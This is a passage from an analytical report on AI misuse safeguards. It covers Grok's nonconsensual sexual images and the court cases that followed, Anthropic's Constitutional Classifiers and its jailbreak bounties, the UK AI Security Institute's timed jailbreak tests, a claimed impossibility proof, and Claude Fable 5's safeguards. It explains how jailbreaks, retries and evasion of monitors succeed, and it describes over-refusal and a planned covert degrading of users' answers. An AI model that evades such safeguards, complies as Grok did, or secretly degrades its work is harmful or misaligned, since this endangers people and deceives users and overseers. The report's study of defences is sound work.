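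That is true of determined users, but it does not explain why Grok complied with requests that three rival chatbots refused. Reuters did not test whether persistence or a jailbreak would have made the rivals comply, so the comparison applies only to people who ask directly, and they do most of the harm with this kind of image.

Most of them had apparently not been making such pictures elsewhere. Tools for sexualising photographs existed before Grok's editing feature, and Conger and colleagues cite research that found one of the largest forums for fake sexual material held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Videos take more work than still pictures, so the totals are not directly comparable. Still, the jump to 1.8 million images in nine days suggests that Grok attracted many casual users who had never bothered to use a specialist site.

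The delay in imposing the limits did more damage than the gaps in them. Grok had already posted most of the images in the center's count before the paywall began, and blocking new images did not remove those already in circulation. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the center's sample were still accessible on January 15.

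The EU's Digital Services Act gave X a legal reason to prepare earlier, because it requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) says that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites press reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

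### Courts and regulators

Governments reacted within days. France opened an investigation on January 2, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on January 12. Ofcom began a formal investigation of X the same day and can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). California's attorney general ordered the company on January 16 to stop generating explicit images of people without their consent, and the European Commission opened a case on January 26. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks after X announced its restrictions, even though Reuters was still getting sexualised images from Grok at the end of the month.

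Offlimits, a centre that works on online sexual abuse, sued in a Dutch court because it thought regulators were moving too slowly. On March 9 xAI and X assured Offlimits in writing that Grok could no longer make sexual abuse material. Jahangir's *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content* (2026) reports that Offlimits used Grok that same day to make a sexualised video of a real person. On March 26 the court ordered xAI to stop generating sexual images of people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, with a penalty of €100,000 a day, which Anews' *Dutch court bans Grok from generating nonconsensual undressed images* (2026) says is capped at €10 million. The court rejected xAI's argument that users were responsible, because xAI controls what Grok can do.

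The Dutch order also protects people whom X's country blocks could not, because it depends on where the person in the picture lives rather than where the user is. Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* points out that someone abroad can make a picture of a person in the UK and circulate it there within minutes. A user inside a blocked country can also use a VPN, as many Pornhub viewers did. xAI cannot easily tell from a photograph where someone lives, and Offlimits' lawyer argued that the company would have to remove the function everywhere.

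xAI has meanwhile tried to hold a user responsible. In July it sued a South Carolina man whom it accuses of generating child sexual abuse material with Grok, its first lawsuit against a user, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. Henderson and Lemley had found no such suit in 2024. Also in July, Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok. xAI also challenged a Minnesota law that forbids companies to let users create such images of identifiable people. An appeals court blocked that law in October, according to The Jakarta Post's *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

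The two largest European investigations have been slower. In October 2026 Ofcom was still deciding whether X had broken the law. A gap in the UK's Online Safety Act meant it could not investigate how people made illegal images in the standalone Grok app. However, it persuaded the company, now called SpaceXAI, to block pornographic image generation in the app for UK users. The European Commission's case was still open in early December.

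Since December 2, the EU has banned AI systems designed to make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that companies put on the market without reasonable safety measures against such use, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Reasonable measures don't have to be perfect, so xAI's point that no guarantee is possible would be a weak defence.

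## Anthropic's classifiers and the people paid to defeat them

Anthropic has paid skilled people to try to get past its Constitutional Classifiers, which guard Claude against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It published the first version in early 2025 and a redesigned one in January 2026. Nobody fully defeated the first prototype, but it refused almost half of ordinary traffic. Four participants got through a later version within a week.

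### From a written list to a filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the model may and may not discuss. The list for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring or producing the most dangerous agents but allows school chemistry, cooking, common medicines and many other subjects. Anthropic's accompanying blog post, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example that Claude may provide a recipe for mustard but not for mustard gas.

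A version of Claude without safety training then writes questions for every item on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other software translates and rephrases these examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic adds harmless text from contractors and trains language models on all of it to tell harmful text from harmless text. If a new danger appears, the company can change the list and generate new examples.

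The first version had two classifiers. One checked the user's prompt. The other checked Claude's answer while Claude was still producing it. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system cut the answer off according to a simple rule:

stop at the first token *t* where P(full answer is harmful, given tokens 1 to *t*) > threshold

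In about 1.2% of 10,000 simulated attacks, the user would have seen harmful information before the classifier stopped the answer.

### The first bounty programme

Anthropic tested a prototype of its classifiers with HackerOne, a company that runs programmes that pay outsiders to find security flaws. It chose 405 people from 800 applicants, including academics, experienced jailbreakers and motivated newcomers. Of these, 183 were active, meaning they made at least 15 requests and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Participants had two months to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions. A jailbreak that worked on all ten would earn $15,000, and a partial success would earn less.

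An answer counted if it had at least half the relevant detail that a Claude model without safeguards gave. A language model graded the answers using a list of key facts for each question.

Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, which is why Anthropic usually puts the figure at over 3,000. None of the 113 reports participants submitted answered all ten questions, but nine answered more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report answered more than five, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports. Anthropic still paid $95,000, nearly all for partial successes.

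The scores probably overstate some of those successes, because the highest-scoring reports often relied on very long answers that picked up points by covering a lot of general information. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a fault in how Anthropic had installed the classifier, which let through up to 128 more tokens after an answer was flagged. They did not count it as a defeat of the classifiers, though a real attacker would still have had the answers. Anthropic's later safeguards report treats such faults as vulnerabilities.

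The bigger problem is that the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. Few customers would pay for a model that refuses that often, so the test mainly showed that very strict filters can resist a universal jailbreak for two months.

### Ten thousand machine-made attacks

Anthropic then trained less restrictive classifiers that covered only chemical weapons, and tested them with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which could be due to chance. They also increased the computation needed to run Claude by 23.7%.

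The 86% figure overstates how often people succeed against ordinary Claude, because Anthropic had discarded prompts that failed even on a model without safety training. On a sample of prompts from the bounty programme, Claude without classifiers gave a harmful answer only about 14% of the time, and the prototype classifiers cut that to 0.5%. In both comparisons, the classifiers were a large improvement over refusal training alone. However, both used prompts written in advance, whereas a determined user can change their approach after a refusal.

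### The public challenge of February 2025

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to get a model protected by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The classifiers used methods similar to those Anthropic later used in its products. In all, 13,960 people tried, and they spent an estimated total of more than 10,000 hours. The company's headline figures cover only the 339 who got past the first question. Those 339 spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats.

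Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants, one of them a team, did so on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one participant's jailbreak universal and another's borderline. The other two had used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. The four received $55,000 in total.

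The four winners were 1.2% of the 339, or 0.03% of everyone who tried. Neither figure measures a determined attacker's chance of success, because the average visitor spent only about 45 minutes on the challenge. The time the winners needed is more useful. Anthropic estimates in its 2025 safeguards report that each spent at least 33 hours, and that the average was 50. That is about a working week for someone skilled, which would deter nearly all casual users but not every determined one.

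The jailbroken answers were also less complete than those of an unguarded model. They scored about 69% as many points for detail, averaged over the eight questions. Part of the gap arose because participants moved on as soon as they had a passing answer. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher.

Two features of the challenge made it easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, and those who passed the sixth question needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback. A novice building a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but it would normally try to fix a weakness it noticed.

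Such fixes can be quick. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a classifier on machine-made variations of the earlier attacks in its bounty data, and the success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took an hour or two, although putting it into service can take days. The extra protection also made the classifier more of an obstacle to scientists, as the share of questions blocked in a set of advanced biology problems rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

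### Why a universal jailbreak is worth more than a narrow one

Anthropic offered twice as much for a universal jailbreak as for getting through all eight questions by any means. Arithmetic shows why. Suppose a project needs *n* forbidden answers, each request gets through with probability *p*, and the attacker can try each question *k* times. If the tries are independent,

chance of getting every answer = (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ)ⁿ

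If a user needs ten answers and each request has a 50% chance of getting past the classifiers, the chance of getting all ten on the first try is about 0.1%. If nothing limits retries, five tries at each question raise that chance to about 73%.

An account ban is one such limit. Suppose the company closes an account after its third blocked request. The table compares a jailbreak that works half the time with a nearly universal one that works 90% of the time.

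| Chance of getting all ten answers | Each request passes 50% of the time | Each request passes 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One try at each question | 0.1% | 35% |
| Five tries at each question | 73% | over 99.9% |
| Unlimited tries until the third block | 2% | 89% |

The ban stops most users of the unreliable jailbreak because they keep triggering the classifiers. Someone with a nearly universal jailbreak usually finishes before the ban takes effect. But bans work only if users can't easily return. A user of the 50% jailbreak who opens a new account after each ban and keeps earlier answers would need about four accounts on average.

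In practice, tries are not independent, since a request that fails once is more likely to fail again. In the first bounty programme, participants got the easiest question answered in more than 30 reports and the hardest in only four. A single well-guarded step can stall a project. If nine of the ten questions have a 50% chance per try but the last has only 5%, five tries at each will get all ten answered 17% of the time, compared with 73% if every question had a 50% chance.

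An attacker who gets an answer may still be unable to use it. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a calculation in which a step succeeds 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Based on their best participant's results, they assume that an attacker using a guarded AI model gets full detail on 60% of steps and half on the rest. For a ten-step project, this implies about a 7% chance of success, compared with 60% for an unguarded model. They present the calculation only as an illustration. In practice, novices could recover from some mistakes by asking further questions, and steps differ in difficulty.

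### What changed in January 2026

The first version checked questions and answers separately. Further testing showed that attackers could exploit this, because some answers look harmless without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two filters with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the question. The new classifier roughly halved the rate of serious flaws but needed 50% more computation than the two filters.

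They then reduced the computation needed by putting a probe in front of the classifier to score every conversation. The probe is a simple formula applied to Claude's activations, which Claude has to compute anyway, so it adds almost no computation. Using Google's Gemma models as an example, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

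Each conversation used to train the probe had a single label, harmful or harmless, even though a harmful conversation may begin innocently. To keep the probe from learning to flag innocent openings, Cunningham and colleagues gave the most weight in training to the passages it scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not trigger it.

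When the probe's score is high enough, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic, a full classifier checks the conversation too. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A false alarm from the probe therefore leads to a second check rather than an immediate refusal. The probe and the second check together also stop more attacks than either does alone, because they tend to make different mistakes.

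Bounty participants attacked the old design, two intermediate ones and the final system. They tried to get answers to eight questions, and Cunningham and colleagues counted a flaw as high-risk if it produced acceptable answers to more than five. By the end, the largest reward was $35,000.

| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws that answered all eight | Traffic refused | Computing cost (old design = 100) |
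|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage, without probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. The one serious flaw took 30 hours to find and did not work on all eight questions.

The reduction in extra computing is well established. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts it at about 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first version. The paper also claims an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05% of traffic. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the first version for their comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

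The evidence that the final system is harder to beat is weaker, because it faced far fewer attempts than the old design. If it were no stronger, testers would have found an average of about 3.7 high-risk flaws in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have found one or none about one time in nine by chance. They would have found no jailbreak that answered all eight questions about one time in three. These odds assume that testers were equally skilled and motivated in each round. The redesign probably helped, but the number of attempts is too small to show by how much.

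An average refusal rate of 0.05% means that one request in 2,000 is refused, including any that really were forbidden. Scientists probably get refused more often. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable increase in refusals for chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

### How far the tests can be trusted

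Anthropic wrote the questions, built the grader, set the passing score and decided which jailbreaks counted as universal. In the public challenge, four participants obtained all eight answers, but Anthropic describes the result as one universal jailbreak. Any of the four participants' methods would have worked for an attacker who needed those answers.

In Anthropic's favour, it invited the public to beat its system and published the result when they did. It also reviewed its grader and found that corrections would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions to the challenge. Government institutes in the UK and the US tested versions of the newer classifiers, as did FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group. *Constitutional Classifiers++* appeared in the proceedings of ICLR, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference. Outside testing is a more valuable check than peer review here, because reviewers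 can assess a paper's reasoning but can't repeat 1,700 hours of attacks on a private system.

Another objection is that the classifiers cover very few subjects and do nothing about fraud, phishing or faked nude photographs. Anthropic kept them narrow deliberately, because a narrow filter blocks fewer ordinary users and gives fewer people a reason to look for a jailbreak that others could reuse for weapons. Covering more subjects is technically easy, since it mainly requires a longer list, but it increases refusals. When Anthropic applied its improved 2025 methods to the wider set of weapons topics from the first bounty programme, the classifiers refused about 1.74% of traffic. The refusal rate could be higher still for dual-use security work, which the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 also cover.

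The bounties' success also depends on who takes part. At the challenge winners' average pace, the $26,000 maximum that Anthropic offered in May 2025 works out to $520 an hour. That is good pay for a freelancer who succeeds, but most participants earn nothing. A government or criminal group with a working jailbreak would have little reason to report it. Participants also had limited reason to improve a jailbreak once it produced passing answers, although later rounds paid somewhat more for extra detail.

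Anthropic replies that the most worrying attacker is a novice who picks up someone else's jailbreak. On this view, the bounties need to alert the company to usable jailbreaks before they spread, even if they don't attract the world's best attackers. Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. These measures are a reasonable defence against methods that circulate openly, but they offer less protection against a skilled group that keeps its method to itself, a scenario Anthropic considers unlikely.

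Cunningham and colleagues report that no bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. They report no comparable success against the final system. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from a US think tank, describes Anthropic's January results as real progress. It adds that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed an automated method the following month that has made jailbreaks easier to find. The times from Anthropic's bounty programmes may therefore overstate how long a well-equipped attacker needs.

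## The UK AI Security Institute's timed tests

Anthropic's bounty programmes tested only Anthropic's own safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, employs experts who attack the safeguards of several companies' models, often in partnership with those companies. It records how long the experts take to find a universal jailbreak, which allows rough comparisons between companies and between subjects.

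The UK AI Security Institute summed up two years of this work in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to the report, the institute's testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested. One took ten minutes to find and another took most of a working day.

### What the institute times

The testers pose as attackers and try to get answers that break the company's policies, and the institute measures how much expert time this takes. The institute reports that the testers' jailbreaks extract information almost as accurate as that from a similarly capable model without safeguards. Anthropic's small trial, by contrast, suggested that the jailbreak it used made the answers worse.

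In one prominent comparison, the institute measured how often two models released six months apart complied with requests. It cautions that compliance does not show whether the information the model gave was correct or whether a novice could use it.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the institute, Davies (2025) calls expert time a "pretty rough metric". It leaves out the money and computing power used in an attack. It also makes an attack look easy if someone else has already done the hard part and published it.

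### From ten minutes to seven hours

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| One model, other harms against biological misuse | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Recent models from different companies, biological misuse | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the first comparison as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. The institute itself does not name either model or say that the same company made both. Part of the gap arose because the testers already knew the ten-minute jailbreak from public sources but invented the seven-hour one.

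The second comparison helps explain why people disagree about how easy jailbreaking is. A company can truthfully report that its model resists requests about biological weapons while users post other forbidden answers they got from it in minutes. Companies use their strongest classifiers for biology. The institute adds that a subject with few harmless uses is easier to guard, because a strict filter blocks fewer legitimate users. It also found that models answered some forbidden requests without any jailbreak.

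Luck could explain some of these gaps. Suppose each figure comes from a single search and testers have a constant chance of success per hour. If two models were equally hard to break, one search would still take at least 42 times as long as the other in about 5% of cases. A gap of at least tenfold, like the one between companies, would appear in about 18%.

A 2026 test by FAR.AI, described in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, also found that safeguards differ between companies. FAR.AI combined publicly available jailbreaks with a few of its own to make about 1,500 attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of them, while hundreds of universal jailbreaks worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A determined user can therefore avoid the stronger safeguards by switching to Grok or Gemini.

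### Tests in 2026

The institute tested the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 around its release in April 2026. OpenAI reports that the testers developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including long tasks in which the model uses software tools.

OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version because the copy it received was misconfigured. OpenAI says the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from a separate round of outside testing. That shows the company fixed the flaws it knew about, but it is little evidence of how long an expert would need to find another.

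Six hours is far longer than the ten minutes Davies gave for harms outside biology in 2025. By the time of the six-hour test, OpenAI had built cyber safeguards similar to its biological ones, so the difference fits the view that safeguards in a neglected area become harder to break once a company works on them. However, the two tests covered different models and requests.

Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of standard AI processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Penligent, a security vendor, reports that the institute still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* also mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

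Sol had withstood FAR.AI's 1,500 ready-made attacks, which approximate what a persistent amateur can assemble from public sources. It failed the harder test, in which experts studied each refusal and adapted to it.

Expert hours may also become a less useful measure, because the automated method that the UK AI Security Institute published in February 2026 mainly requires computing time.

### Investment and capability

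The institute checked whether more capable models are harder to trick, since they may be better at detecting what a user is after. It used data from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan AI, a security company, in which people attacked AI agents. It compared each model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with how often a selection of the competition's attacks succeeded against it.

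The relationship was weak. In a straight-line fit, differences in GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies notes that more capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but the effect was small compared with the 40-fold gap between the two timed models. He attributes most of the improvement to companies' deliberate work on safeguards.

The competition data cannot establish that explanation because they don't include how much each company invested. A low R² can also occur when the models in a sample have similar scores, or when the score measures capability poorly, and Davies himself calls GPQA flawed. An attack's average success rate also differs from the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak.

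The comparison within a single model is better evidence. When a model's safeguards last five hours on biology and ten minutes on other subjects, general capability can't explain the gap, because it is the same in both tests. The subject and its protection differ, and the institute's testers, who work with the companies, attribute much of the gap to the protection.

If they are right, companies can choose to make a restriction stronger, but doing so also hinders other users. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. It acknowledges that the safeguards also get in the way of harmless users, and it lets them retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

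### What the times mean for a determined user

A simple model turns these times into chances of success. Assume that an attacker has the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every hour of trying, and that the search takes *m* hours on average. Then

chance of success within *t* hours = 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*)

where e is about 2.718. The table applies this to average times of ten minutes and seven hours. It adds an invented novice who takes ten times as long as the expert, because the institute expects that a novice would need "far longer" but gives no figure.

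| Time the attacker will spend | Average of 10 minutes | Average of 7 hours | Average of 70 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 63% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 2 hours | over 99.9% | 25% | 3% |
| 8 hours | over 99.9% | 68% | 11% |
| 40 hours | over 99.9% | 99.7% | 44% |

Almost anyone with the testers' skill can get past the weaker restriction in an evening. Three in four of them give up on the stronger one after two hours without succeeding, but nearly all of those who spend a week on it get through. The stronger restriction therefore deters skilled people who are mildly determined but only slows down those who are very determined. It remains uncertain whether a novice would succeed, even with a full week.

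The percentages are less precise than they look. If seven hours comes from one search, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours. The chance of success also probably changes during a search. Attackers learn from failed attempts, which raises it, but they also try their best ideas first, which lowers it.

The calculation also assumes that the company lets the attacker carry on. Suppose instead that it detects the attacker and closes their account after an average of three hours of trying, again at a constant rate. An attacker who needs ten minutes on average to find a jailbreak would find one before the ban 95% of the time, compared with 30% for one who needs seven hours. Stronger safeguards therefore make account bans more effective too, because a slower search gives the company more failed attempts to notice. The slower attacker could raise their chance from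 30% to 83% by using five accounts in succession.

The institute's ten-minute result with a public method shows that sharing helps attackers. Many unskilled people can also do the work of one expert. If 100 amateurs search independently and each needs 700 hours on average, the first succeeds after seven hours on average. A real crowd would be slower, because amateurs who copy the same tricks from the same forum are not searching independently. In Anthropic's public challenge, which had 339 serious participants, the safeguards held until the sixth day.

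A shared jailbreak is also easier for the company to find and block, so an attacker who wants a method to last has a reason to keep it secret.

### Whether a perfect restriction is possible

No restriction the institute tested was perfect, but its results don't show whether a perfect one is possible. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), claims to have proved that it is not. He first set out the argument in a manuscript, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), and the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026. In June, NIST announced in *Mathematical Proof Supports a Transition* that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust" against adversarial prompts.

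The proof adapts a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931, in a version by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin from 1974. Gödel showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. Vassilev considers the prompts that a policy blocks, and a "checker" that can verify statements about them when someone supplies a proof. The manuscript's argument has four steps:

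1. If prompts can be of any length, the policy blocks infinitely many of them, because adding a harmless sentence to a blocked prompt makes a longer one that the policy should also block.
2. Take the statement "every program that prints prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt, so the statement must be true of some blocked prompts.
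3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of them. A program could then search through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it found that case, and print the prompt.
4. Writing down the number *n* takes only about log₂ *n* bits, and the rest of the search program has a fixed length. For large *n* the whole program is shorter than *n* bits, yet it prints a prompt that no program so short can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker cannot verify the statement.

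Vassilev concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this does not follow from the steps in the manuscript. The statement that the checker cannot verify is about the length of the programs that print a prompt, while a filter has to assess the request in the prompt. It can block a request for bomb-making instructions without any information about those programs. A filter that blocks every prompt is a counterexample, because Chaitin's theorem applies to it as to any other filter, yet no jailbreak gets past it.

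Vassilev offers a second version for real models, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a table could in principle list the right decision for each one, but it would be far too large to build. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words and word fragments), there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Vassilev likewise writes that no organisation could test every prompt. This obstacle is practical rather than logical, but it is a good reason to expect gaps in any filter.

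Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's output has a given property, unless every program's output has that property or none does. So if a user can ask a model to run any program, a filter that checks only the request cannot always predict whether the answer will be harmful.

Rice's theorem assumes that programs can run for any length of time and that the filter must be right about all of them. A commercial model stops after a limited time, so the company can wait for the answer and check it, as the classifiers on Claude do. This check can still fail if the classifier is less capable than the model. The institute warns that an attacker and a capable model could converse in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model cannot read.

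*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), a preprint, uses theorems by Gödel and Rice, along with related results, to argue that nobody can certify that a very capable AI system will always stay within its safety limits. The paper is about proof in advance, which is separate from filtering. A system that nobody can certify as safe may still have no flaw that an attacker can find.

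A much simpler limit is that a filter that reads only text must treat identical requests alike. If the hospital engineer and the thief send the same request, the filter will either refuse her or help him. Vassilev similarly points out that a request to show how people break the encryption used by banks could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a burglar. Verified access is a way round this limit.

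### Why an imperfect restriction can still be useful

A company deciding whether to build another classifier needs to know how long a jailbreak would take to find. Even a valid proof that some jailbreak always exists would not show this, because it would apply equally to a model that can be jailbroken in ten minutes and to one that takes ten years.

NIST draws a similar lesson from Vassilev's work. His proof doesn't include a method for attackers to use. He recommends that companies keep searching for new jailbreaks, update their safeguards against the ones they find, and prepare to limit the damage when one succeeds. He wants to reach a point where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources".

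Current restrictions make jailbreaking too expensive for some attackers but not for others. At an assumed $200 an hour, seven hours of expert work costs $1,400. Few people would spend that out of curiosity, but a criminal group or a government could easily afford it. Even at $14,000, the restriction would mainly stop people who have neither the skill to find a jailbreak nor the money to buy one.

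The institute also argues that imperfect safeguards are valuable because they delay misuse. The cost of building a model with a given ability has tended to fall quickly, so a dangerous ability that only the most advanced models have today will later appear in cheaper ones, some without safeguards. Strong restrictions on the leading models can postpone cheap, widespread misuse. The institute calls this interval an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can use the new ability themselves, for example to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them.

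How much the delay helps depends on what defenders do with it. Even a short delay helps a hospital that repairs its records system within a month, but it does almost nothing for one that never installs updates. The delay is also shorter for some attackers, because anyone who can spend a week on a jailbreak, or get one from someone who has, does not need to wait for the cheaper models.

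## The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict access to Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic took the model offline for everyone. The company accepted that its safeguards had let something through but disputed how much this mattered, saying that weaker models could do the same things.

### One model at two levels of access

Anthropic released the underlying model on June 9 in two forms. According to the *System Card* (2026), they have the same parameters but different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5, which has classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI models, and attempts to copy the model. Mythos 5, which lacks the relevant safeguards, is available only to vetted users. The first were partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend critical software.

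When a classifier blocks a request in Anthropic's apps, the request falls back to Claude Opus 4.8. How much this limits a determined user depends on how much weaker Opus 4.8 is. Anthropic's tests compare Opus 4.8 with Mythos 5 running without safeguards.

| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| Find a flaw without clues and crash the program | 80.0% | 61.5% |
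| Turn known Firefox crashes into a full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |

Opus 4.8 was nearly as good at reproducing flaws but rarely turned one into a working attack, even though the Firefox test left out some of the browser's usual defences. Fallback therefore hinders an attacker most at the exploit stage.

In another test of exploit writing, Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 sessions. The flag came after 27 steps on average, so a user would have received some early work before the block. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does. That holds for people who ask openly, but these sessions did not test whether a jailbreak could evade the classifiers.

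Developers who use Fable 5 through its API, the interface that lets other software use the model, must set up a fallback themselves, or their blocked requests will fail. *Behold Mythos!* reports that business customers must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to help it manage malicious activity.

OpenAI similarly limits the cyber features of GPT-6 Astra and gives vetted security professionals much fuller access. Both companies sell the full capability to people they have checked and rely on classifiers to withhold it from everyone else.

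### Why the classifiers block harmless requests

Some of Fable 5's false refusals are deliberate. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to be harmful. If it blocks everything above 50, it will miss a disguised attack that scores 40. Lowering the limit to 20 catches that attack, but also blocks a programmer's ordinary debugging question that scores 30. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the band of probably harmless requests that it chooses to block.

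Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It expected the extra blocks to frustrate users but accepted this so that it could release the model's other abilities widely. In the month before launch, it also moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on cyber safeguards.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Anthropic grades a jailbreak as minor, below narrow harmful and universal jailbreaks, if it unblocks only something inside the margin or, at worst, something ambiguous. It gave that grade to every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30.

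News of a jailbreak is harder to interpret when a company leaves a wide margin by blocking many harmless requests. The more of these it blocks, the easier it is for someone to get past a block without obtaining anything dangerous, and the headline is the same as it would be for a serious failure.

### A safeguard that users could not see

The first public complaint concerned a different restriction, on using Fable 5 to develop rival frontier models. Users whose cyber or biology requests fell back to Opus 4.8 saw a notice from the start. But for frontier AI development, Anthropic planned to have Fable 5 still respond and to make it less effective without telling the user, for example by changing the prompt. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

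Anthropic disclosed the plan in the system card and dropped it within 48 hours, after an angry reaction, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. The company apologised and explained that it had wanted secrecy because users can probe a safeguard they can see, so a visible one has to be broader to withstand them. It warned that the change would mean more false refusals while it improved the classifiers.

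When a block is visible, determined users can see which wording failed, change it and try again. CNAS, a US think tank, notes that the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack also needs only a system's outward responses. Hiding the block would have denied attackers that information.

Mowshowitz accepts this reasoning but still calls the secret version unacceptable. Even if it affected only 0.03% of requests, many more people would suspect sabotage whenever an answer about machine learning looked odd. He would prefer a visible downgrade that affected ten times as many requests. His argument is persuasive because distrusting every answer is worse for a user than occasionally getting a weaker model.

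### From a jailbreak report to an export order

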